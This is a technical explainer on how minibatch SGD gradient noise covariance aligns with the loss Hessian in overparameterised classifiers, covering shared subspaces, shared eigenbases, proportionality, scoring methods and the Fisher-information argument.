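# How minibatch gradient noise aligns with the loss Hessian in classifiers trained to zero error

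## Gradient noise, curvature and three meanings of alignment

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train a neural network, changes the network's weights in small steps to lower a loss function, which measures how badly the network does on its training examples. Finding the best direction for each step exactly would take a pass over the whole training set, so SGD estimates it from a small random minibatch, which adds random error, or noise, to every step. In classifiers that already fit their training data, this noise is far from uniform and is largest along the directions in weight space where the loss curves most. Researchers call this match between noise and curvature "alignment", and they use the word for at least three different claims, some much stronger than others.

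The match between gradient noise and curvature drew attention because it may affect which solutions SGD reaches. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, argued that SGD escapes sharp minima, around which the loss rises quickly, faster when its noise is concentrated along steep directions than when noise of the same total size is spread evenly.

### The noise and its covariance

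Write w for the weights, N for the number of training examples, and L(w) for the loss averaged over all of them. The per-sample gradient gᵢ is the vector of derivatives of the loss on example i, one entry per weight. The full gradient g is the average of all the gᵢ. A step of plain minibatch SGD draws B examples, averages their gradients, multiplies the result by a learning rate and subtracts it from the weights. The difference between the minibatch average and g is the gradient noise. It averages to zero over many draws, and its covariance matrix is

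C = (1/B) [ (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ − ggᵀ ].

C, which many papers write as Σ, has one row and one column per weight. For any unit vector v, vᵀCv is the variance of the noise along v. Because of the factor 1/B, making the batch four times as large cuts this variance to a quarter.

The formula assumes that SGD draws each example independently, but training code usually samples without replacement. *How Noise Affects the Hessian Spectrum in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Wei and Schwab, 2019) corrects for this with a factor of 1 − B/N. The correction rarely matters. In the main image-classification experiment of *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (Zhang, Yang and Tu, 2026), the batch size was 128 and the training set had 20,000 images, so the factor is 0.994. The factor also scales all of C equally, so it doesn't change C's eigenvectors.

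Near a minimum, most authors drop the last term, ggᵀ, because the full gradient is zero at the minimum. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) note in *On the interplay between noise and curvature* that the covariance is the same with or without the subtraction wherever the full gradient is zero. The per-sample gradients need not be zero there, as Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) point out in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*. For example, gradients of +3 and −3 from two examples on a single weight average to zero, but their variance is 9.

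Real training stops near such a point, never exactly on it, so the size of g in practice matters. Liao and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*, compared the length of g with that of each class's average gradient. They used a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a fully connected network) trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST and a two-layer convolutional network (CNN) trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. In both, g was much shorter throughout training. This comparison is fairly demanding because gradients already partly cancel within each class average. Even where ggᵀ is not negligible, it affects the noise only along the direction of g.

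### Curvature and its spectrum

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the weights. It is the average of the per-sample Hessians h_p, each computed from the loss on one example p. From a minimum, a short step of length ε along a unit vector v raises the loss by about ½ε²vᵀHv, so vᵀHv is the curvature along v.

H multiplies each of its eigenvectors by a number, the eigenvalue, which is the curvature in that direction. The eigenvectors can always be chosen at right angles to one another, so they form a new set of axes for weight space, the Hessian eigenbasis, in which H is diagonal. For example, if a toy loss has two weights and H = diag(4, 1), meaning 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, a step of 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by 0.02 along the first axis and by 0.005 along the second.

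The loss Hessian of a real network has thousands or millions of eigenvalues of very unequal size. Sagun and colleagues computed the whole spectrum for a network with about 5,000 weights and found that most eigenvalues were near zero and a handful were much larger. The large ones are called outliers. The rest form the bulk, which *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) defines as the eigenvalues that seem to follow a continuous distribution when plotted as a histogram.

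The number of outlier eigenvalues grows with the number of classes, K. Sagun and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data with 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 clusters, and each time the number of eigenvalues above the gap equalled the number of clusters. Recent work more often finds K − 1. The boundary between the outliers and the bulk can be unclear. For a ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network, trained on ten classes, *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports eight eigenvalues clearly above the bulk and a ninth close to zero. This result comes from a single numerical estimate on 128 images, so it is weak evidence for or against a ninth outlier.

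The spectrum of the noise covariance C is shaped much like that of the Hessian H. Liao and Kyrillidis found K − 1 = 9 outliers and a bulk in both spectra for the MLP and the two-layer CNN. In a three-layer CNN with batch normalisation (which rescales activations using batch statistics), neither spectrum had a gap between the outliers and the bulk.

Overparameterisation partly explains the near-zero bulk. A network is overparameterised when it has far more weights than training examples. A typical experimental example is the MLP of Liao and Kyrillidis, which has about 235,000 weights and 10,000 training images. The definition is loose, and Sagun and colleagues list several versions and say that a realistic one should take the architecture into account. Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, note that an overparameterised network has many global minima, all with zero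 training loss. These minima join up into valleys, and a step along the valley floor leaves the loss unchanged, so the curvature in that direction is zero.

A counting argument can explain the many flat directions only when weights outnumber examples. If the network has a single output and M weights, and the part of H built from first derivatives dominates, then N examples can supply at most N curved directions, so at least M − N eigenvalues must be zero. But *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) argues that the bulk of near-zero eigenvalues remains even when examples far outnumber weights. It attributes the eigenvalue clusters to hidden symmetries of a nearby reference configuration. Whatever the cause, most directions are nearly flat, so a claim about "the" relation between C and H usually depends on a small minority of directions.

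After training, the Hessian also has some slightly negative eigenvalues, much smaller in magnitude than the outliers. Sagun and colleagues still saw them after SGD had run for a long time without meaningful progress, so training ends only approximately at a minimum.

### Zero error is not zero loss

A classifier has zero training error when the correct class gets the highest score on every training example. Minimizing the loss requires more than this, and how much more depends on the loss function.

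Most classifiers use softmax cross-entropy. The softmax function turns the network's K scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum, and the loss on an example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. For example, if there are ten classes and the correct one scores 5 while the others score 0, the network classifies the example correctly with a probability of 0.94, and the loss is 0.059. If all the scores double, the loss drops to 0.0004. It keeps falling as the scores grow but reaches zero only if they become infinite, which requires infinite weights. Zhang and colleagues stress that a cross-entropy classifier therefore has nonzero per-sample gradients at any finite weights, however well it fits.

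With squared error (half the squared difference between output and target), an overparameterised network can instead fit its targets exactly at finite weights. At such a point, called an interpolating minimum, every per-sample gradient is zero, so C is the zero matrix.

"Near convergence" therefore describes two situations. Under cross-entropy, the loss is small but positive, and both the loss and the noise would keep shrinking with more training without reaching zero. Under squared error, training can approach a point where the noise vanishes, so any statement about the shape of C can only apply to the approach to that point.

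This contrast is less clear in experiments. Zhang and colleagues trained their cross-entropy models to 100% training accuracy but their squared-error models only to above 95%. They also applied the squared error to softmax outputs, which cannot equal the usual targets of 0 and 1 at finite weights, so zero loss is unreachable with this loss too. Wei and Schwab used label smoothing, which replaces the hard 0 and 1 targets with slightly softer ones, so that cross-entropy would have a true minimum. They mention that ordinary cross-entropy gave similar results.

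### Shared subspace, shared eigenbasis, proportionality

The weakest claim is that C and H share a leading subspace, meaning that the k most curved directions and the k noisiest directions span the same k-dimensional subspace of weight space. Liao and Kyrillidis measure this with the overlap (1/k)‖UᵀV‖², where the columns of U and V are the two sets of directions and the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. At k = 9 it was close to 1 in both their MLP and their two-layer CNN, whereas two random nine-dimensional subspaces in the MLP would have an overlap of about 0.00004. *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues, 2023) proves for a simplified setting, one- and two-layer networks on high-dimensional mixture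 data, that the outlier directions of the Hessian and of the gradient matrix align with a common low-dimensional subspace.

A second claim is that C and H share an eigenbasis, so one set of axes makes both matrices diagonal. Because C and H are symmetric, this is equivalent to saying that they commute, CH = HC. Noise along one curvature direction is then uncorrelated with noise along another.

The strongest claim is that C is proportional to H, so that C = cH for a single number c. Wei and Schwab assume this in their analysis, with c = (1/B)(1 − B/N).

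The toy Hessian H = diag(4, 1) separates the three. In the last row, C is diag(8, 1) rotated by 45 degrees.

| C | Same leading direction as H | Same eigenvectors | Proportional to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(8, 2) | yes | yes | yes, C = 2H |
| diag(8, 1) | yes | yes | no, the ratios are 2 and 1 |
| diag(1, 8) | no | yes | no |
| [[4.5, 3.5], [3.5, 4.5]] | no | no | no |

The rotated matrix has the same eigenvalues as diag(8, 1), so the two can't be told apart by their spectra alone. Unlike diag(8, 1), the rotated matrix has off-diagonal entries of 3.5, which means that noise along the steep axis is correlated with noise along the shallow one.

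The third row matters for ordering the meanings by strength, because C and H can commute even when the noisiest direction is the flattest. A shared eigenbasis therefore implies a shared leading subspace only if the noise also rises with the curvature. A shared leading subspace also does not imply shared eigenvectors. If we add a third, perfectly flat and noiseless direction to the rotated example, the top two directions of C and H span the same plane, with an overlap of exactly 1, but the eigenvectors within that plane still differ by 45 degrees.

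Papers switch between these meanings, not always explicitly. Zhu and colleagues call C "aligned" if the noise variance along the single most curved direction exceeds some positive multiple of that direction's share of the total curvature. The rotated matrix passes this test with a multiple of 0.625, and so does noise spread evenly over both axes. The condition is harder to meet in high dimensions, where evenly spread noise has only a tiny share of its variance along any one direction. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) describes the noise variance in any direction as proportional to the curvature "up to constants", which is looser than C = cH. For example, diag(8, 1) qualifies because its variance always lies between one and two times the curvature. The evidence also varies in what it tests. A short review in *Anti-Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023)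 cites three studies that test different properties. One compared curvature and variance direction by direction, one reported a high cosine similarity between the whole matrices, and one plotted matching entries in the Hessian eigenbasis.

Thomas and colleagues give an example in which the second and third meanings differ as much as possible. The task is to estimate the mean of some data points by minimising squared distance. The Hessian is the identity matrix, so curvature is equal in every direction, while the gradient covariance is the covariance of the data. The identity commutes with every matrix, so the two matrices share an eigenbasis whatever the data. They are proportional only if the data have equal variance in every direction.

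### What units the factor must carry

Dimensional analysis gives an objection to the claim that C is proportional to H. A gradient is a change in loss per change in weight, so C, which is built from products of two gradients, has units of loss squared over weight squared. H has units of loss over weight squared. If C = cH, then c has units of loss.

Measuring cross-entropy in bits instead of natural-log units multiplies the loss and H by 1.44 and C by 2.08. The ratio of C to H therefore grows by 44%, although the network and its training data are unchanged. Eigenvectors and subspaces stay the same, so the objection does not apply to the two weaker meanings of alignment.

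Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that strict proportionality is ruled out seems slightly too strong. The argument excludes only a universal constant that holds however the loss is scaled. C can still equal 2H at one fixed set of weights, and the two can be proportional if the factor itself scales with the loss. A fixed factor is also possible in principle if the loss has a fixed unit, as cross-entropy does when defined with the natural logarithm. This doesn't show that a fitted classifier actually has such a factor. The case for that relies on the Fisher information matrix, which is related to both C and H.

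Linear regression, another example from Thomas and colleagues, has a legitimate factor relating C to H. Suppose a single output is a linear function of the input plus random label noise of variance σ². At the true weights, with a batch size of one, C = σ²H exactly. The average loss there is σ²/2, so the factor is twice the loss.

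## Computing the two matrices and scoring their alignment

Testing any of the three claims requires computing C and H at the same weights and scoring how well they match. The choices made in each step can change the result.

### Choosing a checkpoint and a block of weights

Testing a claim about fitted classifiers requires a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from after the network has fitted its training data. In one run, Zhang and colleagues trained an MLP on MNIST with cross-entropy loss for 100 epochs (passes over the training set), and it reached 100% training accuracy at around epoch 30.

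C and H should also come from the same checkpoint, because Hessian eigenvectors move during training. *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (Marjankowska, Modugno and Barucca, 2026) tracked the leading Hessian eigenvector of a small MLP through 100,000 steps. The eigenvector gradually settled with SGD, but with Adam, which scales each weight's step separately, it kept turning until it was almost as far from its earlier position as the leading eigenvectors of two unrelated random networks are from each other.

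The two matrices must also be computed from the same loss. Random data augmentation and batch normalisation can change the loss between evaluations even when the weights are the same. *Decentralized SGD with Controlled Disagreement Finds Flatter Minima* (2026) fixes the random seed so that every evaluation uses the same examples and augmentation. Zhang and colleagues left batch normalisation out of their CNNs so that minibatch sampling was the only source of noise.

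The full matrices are usually too large to store. Zhang and colleagues' MLP for CIFAR-10 has about 3.1 million weights, so its Hessian would take 78 terabytes at eight bytes per entry. They instead used only the 50-by-50 weight matrix between the last two hidden layers, whose 2,500-by-2,500 Hessian takes 50 megabytes. In the CNNs, they used the 2,560 weights in the 128-by-20 matrix that follows the convolutional layers.

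This block holds less than 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 MLP's weights, and an eigenvector of a block need not be an eigenvector of the full Hessian. When Zhang and colleagues computed a joint Hessian for several layers of an MLP, the parts that couple one layer to another were substantial. A result for one block therefore may not hold for the full Hessian.

### Estimating C from gradients

The direct method computes the gradient of every training example with respect to the chosen block and uses these gradients in the formula for C. With 20,000 images and 2,500 weights, the table of gradients has 50 million entries and takes up 400 megabytes. C is then exact for that training set.

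We can use less compute by drawing n minibatches, computing one gradient for each, and taking the covariance of these n vectors. This doesn't require the full gradient, which cancels when we subtract one independent minibatch gradient from another. Half the average outer product of such differences equals C.

With few minibatches, the estimate is rough. A variance estimated from 200 roughly normal draws has a standard error of about 10%. An estimate from n gradients also has at most n nonzero eigenvalues, so with 200 gradients and 2,500 weights, at least 2,300 directions will appear to have no noise even if they have some.

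Some studies average the outer products of the minibatch gradients without subtracting the mean, which gives C + ggᵀ in expectation, where g is the full gradient. For example, if C = diag(8, 2) and g = (0, 4), the uncentred matrix is diag(8, 18), so the direction with less noise appears to have more. The error matters more for large batches, because C shrinks in proportion to 1/B and ggᵀ does not. Averaging the uncentred outer products of single-example gradients and dividing by B gives a smaller error of ggᵀ/B, which shrinks at the same rate as C.

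### Computing H and changing the basis

Automatic differentiation can multiply H by any vector v without storing H. The program computes the gradient, takes its dot product with v, and differentiates the resulting number with respect to the weights. This gives Hv with only as much computation as a few gradients. Repeating it for each of the 2,500 coordinate vectors gives every column of a block Hessian exactly.

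For larger networks, researchers use the Lanczos method to find only the leading eigenvectors. It starts from a random vector, repeatedly multiplies by H, and makes each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. In the basis of these vectors, H becomes a small matrix with nonzero entries only on and next to the diagonal. The largest eigenvalues of this small matrix quickly approach those of H. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (2026) uses this method on a Hessian with 410,880 rows, which would take about 1.35 terabytes to store in full. The 5,000 leading eigenvectors it computes take about 16 gigabytes. The method works less well in the near-zero bulk, where the eigenvalues are close together.

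Per-sample Hessians need even more memory, because one 50-megabyte matrix for each of 20,000 images would take a terabyte. Zhang and colleagues say that this memory requirement restricted them to small models, and that they used subsets of the data wherever they needed per-sample Hessians.

The last step is to rewrite C in the Hessian eigenbasis as C̃ = VᵀCV, where the columns of V are the eigenvectors of H. The diagonal entry C̃ᵢᵢ is the noise variance along eigenvector i, and the off-diagonal entry C̃ᵢⱼ is the covariance between the noise along i and along j. With only k eigenvectors, it is enough to take the dot product of each gradient with each eigenvector and compute the covariance of the k resulting numbers across gradients. If C and H share an eigenbasis and the eigenvalues of H are all different, C̃ is diagonal.

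### Scores for shared eigenvectors

Three scores measure how far C̃ is from diagonal. The earlier example, with H = diag(4, 1) and the rotated noise matrix C = [[4.5, 3.5], [3.5, 4.5]], illustrates all three. Here H is diagonal, so C̃ = C.

The normalised commutator error is ‖CH − HC‖ / (‖C‖‖H‖), with the same norm as in the subspace overlap. It is zero exactly when the two matrices share an eigenbasis. In the example, CH − HC has zeros on the diagonal and ±10.5 off the diagonal, so its norm is 14.8. Dividing by 8.06 × 4.12 gives about 0.45, which is the largest error that any rotation of the noise matrix C can give with this H.

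In the Hessian eigenbasis, each entry of the commutator is C̃ᵢⱼ times the gap between the curvatures of directions i and j. If H were diag(4, 3.9), the same C would score only 0.011. This is partly reasonable, because the choice of axes hardly matters between two directions of almost equal curvature. But the weighting also lets a few very curved directions dominate the score. In the trained networks of Zhang and colleagues, the large off-diagonal entries of C̃ are in its first rows and columns, where the gaps are largest, so the commutator error can exceed even that of a randomly rotated C (C multiplied on both sides by a random orthogonal matrix, which keeps its eigenvalues but destroys any relation to H).

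For this reason they also use the off-diagonal to diagonal ratio, which has no gap weighting. It is the average size of the off-diagonal entries of C̃ divided by the average diagonal entry, which in the example is 3.5/4.5, or about 0.78. A single very noisy direction can still dominate this ratio. Adding a third direction with a noise variance of 1,000, uncorrelated with the other two, lowers the ratio to 0.0035, although the noise along the first two directions is as correlated as before. If the third direction also has a curvature of 500, the commutator error falls from 0.45 to 0.00003.

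The scale-free correlation is Rᵢⱼ = C̃ᵢⱼ / √(C̃ᵢᵢC̃ⱼⱼ), the ordinary correlation coefficient between the noise along i and along j. μ is the average of |Rᵢⱼ| over all pairs of different directions. In the example, R₁₂ is also about 0.78, which matches the ratio only because the two variances are equal. Adding the noisy third direction gives μ = 0.26, because one of the three pairs is strongly correlated and the other two are uncorrelated. Every pair counts equally in μ, so large eigenvalues can't dominate it, but pairs of nearly noiseless directions count as much as the important ones. A small sample inflates μ. With n gradients, two truly uncorrelated directions show an average |R| of about 0.8/√n, which is 0.06 for 200 gradients.

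All three scores ignore the order of the noise variances, so diag(1, 8) gets a perfect zero on each of them.

### Scores for order and size

The overlap of the top-k subspaces depends on which eigenvectors rank in the top k, but not on how they are rotated within each subspace. Marjankowska and colleagues make the same point about training, where a leading subspace can stay fixed while the eigenvectors within it rotate or swap places.

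Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the diagonal entries of C̃ with the order of the Hessian eigenvalues. It is 1 if noise variance always rises with curvature and −1 if it always falls. It ignores off-diagonal entries and can't distinguish noise proportional to curvature from noise that rises faster than curvature. Unlike most of the other scores, it gives the large eigenvalues too little weight. For example, with 1,000 directions, reversing the order of the ten noisiest ones lowers it by only two millionths.

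The cosine between the diagonals in raw weight coordinates requires no change of basis. It is the cosine of the angle between the vector of the individual weights' noise variances and the vector of their curvatures. It needs only one number per weight from each matrix, so researchers can compute it for a whole network. Both vectors are normally positive, so their cosine can be high even when they are unrelated. For example, two unrelated vectors with entries drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75. A cosine near 1 also does not show that the matrices share eigenvectors. The matrices H = [[4, 1], [1, 2]] and C = [[4, −1], [−1, 2]] have identical diagonals, so the cosine between their diagonals is exactly 1, but their leading eigenvectors are 45 degrees apart.

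The trace of HC adds up curvature times noise variance over all the Hessian eigenvectors. It also equals the average of ξᵀHξ over noise vectors ξ, so estimating it takes one Hessian-vector product per noise sample and doesn't require computing either matrix in full. *Decentralized SGD with Controlled Disagreement Finds Flatter Minima* uses this method, subtracting the full-batch gradient from a minibatch gradient and measuring the curvature along the difference. The trace grows with the total amount of noise and curvature, so judging alignment requires a reference value. A natural one is the trace for the same total noise spread evenly over all directions, tr(H)tr(C)/D, where D is the number of weights.

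The table applies these scores to four noise matrices, always with H = diag(4, 1).

| C | Commutator error | Off-diagonal ratio | μ | Top-1 overlap | Spearman | Diagonal cosine | tr(HC) relative to even noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(8, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| diag(8, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.47 |
| diag(1, 8) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| [[4.5, 3.5], [3.5, 4.5]] | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.5 | undefined (tie) | 0.86 | 1.00 |

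The rotated matrix has the same trace as evenly spread noise, because the trace depends only on the diagonal of C̃. The matrix diag(8, 1) has the highest trace, but its noise is more concentrated than proportionality requires, so a larger trace is not evidence of proportionality. The diagonal cosine is nearly the same for diag(8, 1) and the proportional matrix.

### How many directions to keep

Most of these scores depend on how many eigenvectors the researcher keeps. In the example, the overlap is 0.5 for k = 1 and 1 for k = 2. In real networks, Liao and Kyrillidis found the near-perfect overlap specifically at k = K − 1 = 9. If the cutoff falls between two nearly equal eigenvalues, a small error in either matrix can change which direction is kept and lower the overlap.

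Zhang and colleagues calculated the commutator error and the off-diagonal ratio for three windows: all the retained directions, the top 100, and directions 101 to 1,000. To fit the exponent γ, they kept between 200 and 1,500 eigenvalues, depending on the model, the loss and the number of classes. Small differences in γ between their models might therefore partly reflect how many eigenvalues they kept.

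Keeping every direction does not work, because near-zero eigenvalues make the eigenvectors arbitrary. Suppose two directions both have zero curvature, and the noise in their plane is diag(8, 1). Any perpendicular pair of axes in that plane is a valid set of Hessian eigenvectors. One pair gives R₁₂ = 0, and the pair rotated 45 degrees from it gives 0.78 for the same noise. In practice, rounding errors determine which pair is computed. R is especially unreliable here because it divides by the variances, which are also tiny in flat directions. For an MLP trained on MNIST with squared error, Zhang and colleagues' plot of R has a dark block among the flatter directions, which they attribute to eigenvalues that are too small.

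### A diagonal cosine of 1.000

Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026) report the most impressive-looking alignment score in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*. They tested whether C is proportional to the Fisher information matrix F, the average outer product of log-likelihood gradients with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. They trained an MLP on MNIST and a small CNN on CIFAR-10, both with cross-entropy, and took checkpoints at epochs 10 and 15, respectively. They estimated the diagonal of C from 200 minibatches and the diagonal of F from 30.

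The mean cosine between the two diagonals was 1.000 on MNIST, with both SGD and Adam. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.997 with SGD and 0.992 with Adam, and no configuration scored below 0.984. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the two matrices have the same structure in parameter space.

The cosine supports only the narrower claim that the weights with the noisiest gradients also have the largest diagonal entries in F. In a network with a few hundred thousand weights, the diagonal holds only one in every few hundred thousand entries of the matrix, so the eigenvectors remain untested. Ahmed and colleagues list the loss of off-diagonal correlations as a limitation. The result also concerns F, which can differ from H, and the checkpoints come from the middle of training, so it is not direct evidence about C and H in a fitted classifier.

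Their second measurement is harder to accept. They assume that the factor between C and F is the learning rate divided by the batch size, and report relative errors of 0.002 to 0.007 on MNIST and 0.007 to 0.121 on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.01. But variances estimated from 200 minibatches should be off by about 10%, roughly fifty times the smallest of these errors. The covariance of minibatch gradients at fixed weights also doesn't depend on the learning rate, yet the MNIST error stays below 0.01 at four learning rates between 0.001 and 0.1. The small errors therefore probably come from something in the calculation. The paper also describes the assumed factor inconsistently, saying in one passage that it "fails in a structured way" and in another that it "holds closely" on MNIST.

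### Subspace overlap in a small Transformer

Liu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Bregman Divergences in Kronecker-Factored Optimizers*, used the subspace overlap to decide which noise directions an optimizer should use to estimate curvature. They trained a two-layer Transformer, the type of network behind language models, with SGD and squared error on the first 1,000 examples of SST-2, a dataset of sentences labelled by sentiment. They compared C and H separately for the second layer's query, key and value matrices, the weights that determine how words influence one another in that layer.

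Their overlap is the square root of the one Liao and Kyrillidis use, so the numbers look higher. In the table below, the chance level is the value for two random subspaces, assuming each matrix has the usual 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights.

| Weight matrix | Top 5, step 100 | Top 5, step 1,000 | Directions 180–200, step 100 | Directions 180–200, step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.825 | 0.804 | 0.091 | 0.097 |
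| Key | 0.763 | 0.748 | 0.102 | 0.105 |
| Value | 0.896 | 0.855 | 0.098 | 0.103 |
| Chance level | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.072 | 0.072 |

The squared top-5 overlaps range from 0.56 to 0.80, far above the chance level of about 0.001. They fall short of the near-perfect overlap in Liao and Kyrillidis's image classifiers, possibly because of the choice of k. SST-2 has two classes, so if there are K − 1 outliers here, only one of the five directions is an outlier and the other four belong to the bulk.

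Liu and colleagues computed their top-5 numbers from an uncentred matrix built from 200 minibatch gradients, which contains ggᵀ as well as C. Marjankowska and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the gradient lies largely in the most curved directions, so the ggᵀ term could raise the overlap with H independently of the noise. Liu and colleagues also give no training accuracy at either step, so it is unclear whether the network had fitted its data, which might also affect the numbers.

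The lower band is weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues read its overlap, which is barely above chance, as a sign that the smaller noise directions are unreliable guides to curvature. But a matrix built from 200 gradients has at most 200 nonzero eigenvalues, so directions 180 to 200 are the last the sample can supply and the least well estimated. The band score also requires matching ranks. If a noise direction ranked 190th coincided with a curvature direction ranked 170th, it would add nothing to the overlap. A low score could therefore come from a true mismatch, sampling error or a shift in rank. Comparing the band across two independent estimates of C would show how much is sampling error, since a band that differs between estimates can't be expected to match H.

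## Why cross-entropy noise was expected to match the Hessian, and why it does not exactly

The usual argument that the noise covariance C is proportional to the Hessian H relies on the Fisher information matrix F. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, F is exactly one of the two parts of H. The main difference between the formulas for F and C is that F uses labels sampled from the network's predictions, while C uses the training labels. This difference is large in a classifier that fits its training set.

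### Splitting the Hessian

The weights affect the loss on an example only through the K scores. For one example, let zₖ be the score of class k, let qₖ be its softmax probability, and let yₖ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Let J be the matrix of first derivatives of the scores, with one row per class and one column per weight. Differentiating the loss twice gives

h = Jᵀ(diag(q) − qqᵀ)J + Σₖ (qₖ − yₖ)∇²zₖ.

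The first term comes from the curvature of the softmax loss as a function of the scores. Its average over the training set is the Gauss–Newton matrix. The second term comes from the curvature of the scores as functions of the weights, multiplied by the prediction errors qₖ − yₖ. Its average is the residual part of H.

The gradient of the loss on the same example is Jᵀ(q − y). If the label is a random draw from q, then y has mean q and covariance diag(q) − qqᵀ, so the average outer product of the gradient with itself equals the first term above. For softmax cross-entropy, F therefore equals the Gauss–Newton matrix at any weights, whether or not the network fits its data. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) states this for a broader family of output distributions, in which the curvature of the loss with respect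 to the scores doesn't depend on the label.

If the training label replaces the randomly drawn one, the same average gives the empirical Fisher. Subtracting ggᵀ from it and dividing the result by B gives C. Kunstner and colleagues stress that, despite its name, the empirical Fisher is not a sampling estimate of F, because the training labels do not come from the model's predictions.

### The classical argument

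The argument starts from an exact identity. If q is the probability that the network gives to an example's training label, then differentiating −ln q twice and averaging over the training set gives

H = empirical Fisher − average of (∇²q)/q.

Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, use this identity to argue that H is close to B times C. They first drop ggᵀ, citing measurements in which the average gradient had a much smaller norm than the typical per-sample gradient, which leaves C equal to the empirical Fisher divided by B.

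Next they assume that the model is realisable, which means that at some weights, called the true parameters, its predicted probabilities equal the true probabilities of each label given the input. At these weights, the last term of the identity has an expected value of zero. Each label occurs with the probability q that the model gives it, so averaging (∇²q)/q over the labels cancels the division by q and leaves the second derivative of the total probability. This is zero because the total is always 1. With a large enough training set, the sample average should be close to this expected value, which leaves H ≈ BC.

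Zhu and colleagues write the same argument as a chain of five approximations around one exact equality, F = H at the true parameters. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, shorten it to C ≈ F/B ≈ H/B and apply it near minima. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) goes further and states that H and F coincide at any minimum of the loss. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) still derives proportional noise for a model "close to convergence", which it takes to mean that the model's distribution matches the data's.

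The original result applies to weights at which the model's label probabilities match the true ones, but later versions replace this condition with low training loss. Kunstner and colleagues describe this substitution as a common misunderstanding.

### Two objections

Zhang and colleagues object that the realisability condition cannot hold on a training set. Each training image has one fixed label, so the network would have to give that label a probability of exactly 1, which softmax outputs only with infinite weights. This rules out an exact result for any trained network, but C could in principle still approach H/B as the predicted probabilities approach 1.

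Kunstner and colleagues give a stronger reason to doubt the match. The argument for it requires a model that can represent the true label probabilities and enough data, relative to the model's capacity, to find them. A large network may meet the first requirement, but its flexibility also lets it fit the training set almost perfectly. Its per-sample gradients are then close to zero at a minimum, while the Hessian generally is not. Kunstner and colleagues also found that in logistic regression, the empirical Fisher could be arbitrarily far from F when the model was misspecified, even at the minimum and with plenty of data. The misspecified models still classified at least 85% of the examples correctly, against 73% for the correctly specified one, so high accuracy doesn't show that a model is correctly specified.

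The same problem arises in *Dead Directions* (2026), in a proof about cross-entropy classifiers. The error vector q − y goes to zero at weights that memorise the training set, so the proof uses F, with labels drawn from the model, instead of the empirical Fisher.

The assumptions of Jastrzębski and colleagues also conflict with each other. They model the loss near the end of training as a bowl whose minimum has zero loss, and they assume that the per-sample gradient covariance C equals H there. But C is zero at an interpolating minimum like this one, so H would have to be zero too. They use the assumption to derive how the learning rate and batch size set the trade-off between loss and curvature. *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?* (Luo and Wang, 2020) reports numerical results that suggest this relationship may not hold beyond the special case.

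### The two-class calculation

With two classes, the size of the mismatch follows from a short calculation. Only the difference between the correct and the wrong class's scores matters. Call this difference the margin m, and let d be its gradient with respect to the weights. If the network gives the correct class probability 1 − ε, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), its first derivative with respect to m is −ε, and its second derivative is ε(1 − ε). The example therefore adds

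- ε² ddᵀ to the empirical Fisher,
- ε(1 − ε) ddᵀ to the Gauss–Newton matrix,
- −ε∇²m to the residual part of H,

before averaging over the training set. The noise and the Gauss–Newton curvature lie along the same direction d, but they have different weights.

| ε | Loss | Noise weight ε² | Curvature weight ε(1 − ε) | Noise / curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.111 |
| 0.01 | 0.01005 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0101 |

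If ε is the same for every example, the empirical Fisher is exactly ε/(1 − ε) times the Gauss–Newton matrix, so C is exactly proportional to F apart from the ggᵀ term. At ε = 0.01, the constant of proportionality is 99 times smaller than the 1/B of the classical argument. For small ε it is almost exactly the loss divided by B, which agrees with the earlier dimensional argument that the factor must have units of loss.

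C also shrinks faster than H as the fit improves. When ε falls from 0.1 to 0.01, an example's contribution to the noise falls 100-fold, while its contribution to the Gauss–Newton curvature falls only about ninefold. So more training moves C further from H/B, and the approximate version of the classical argument fails too.

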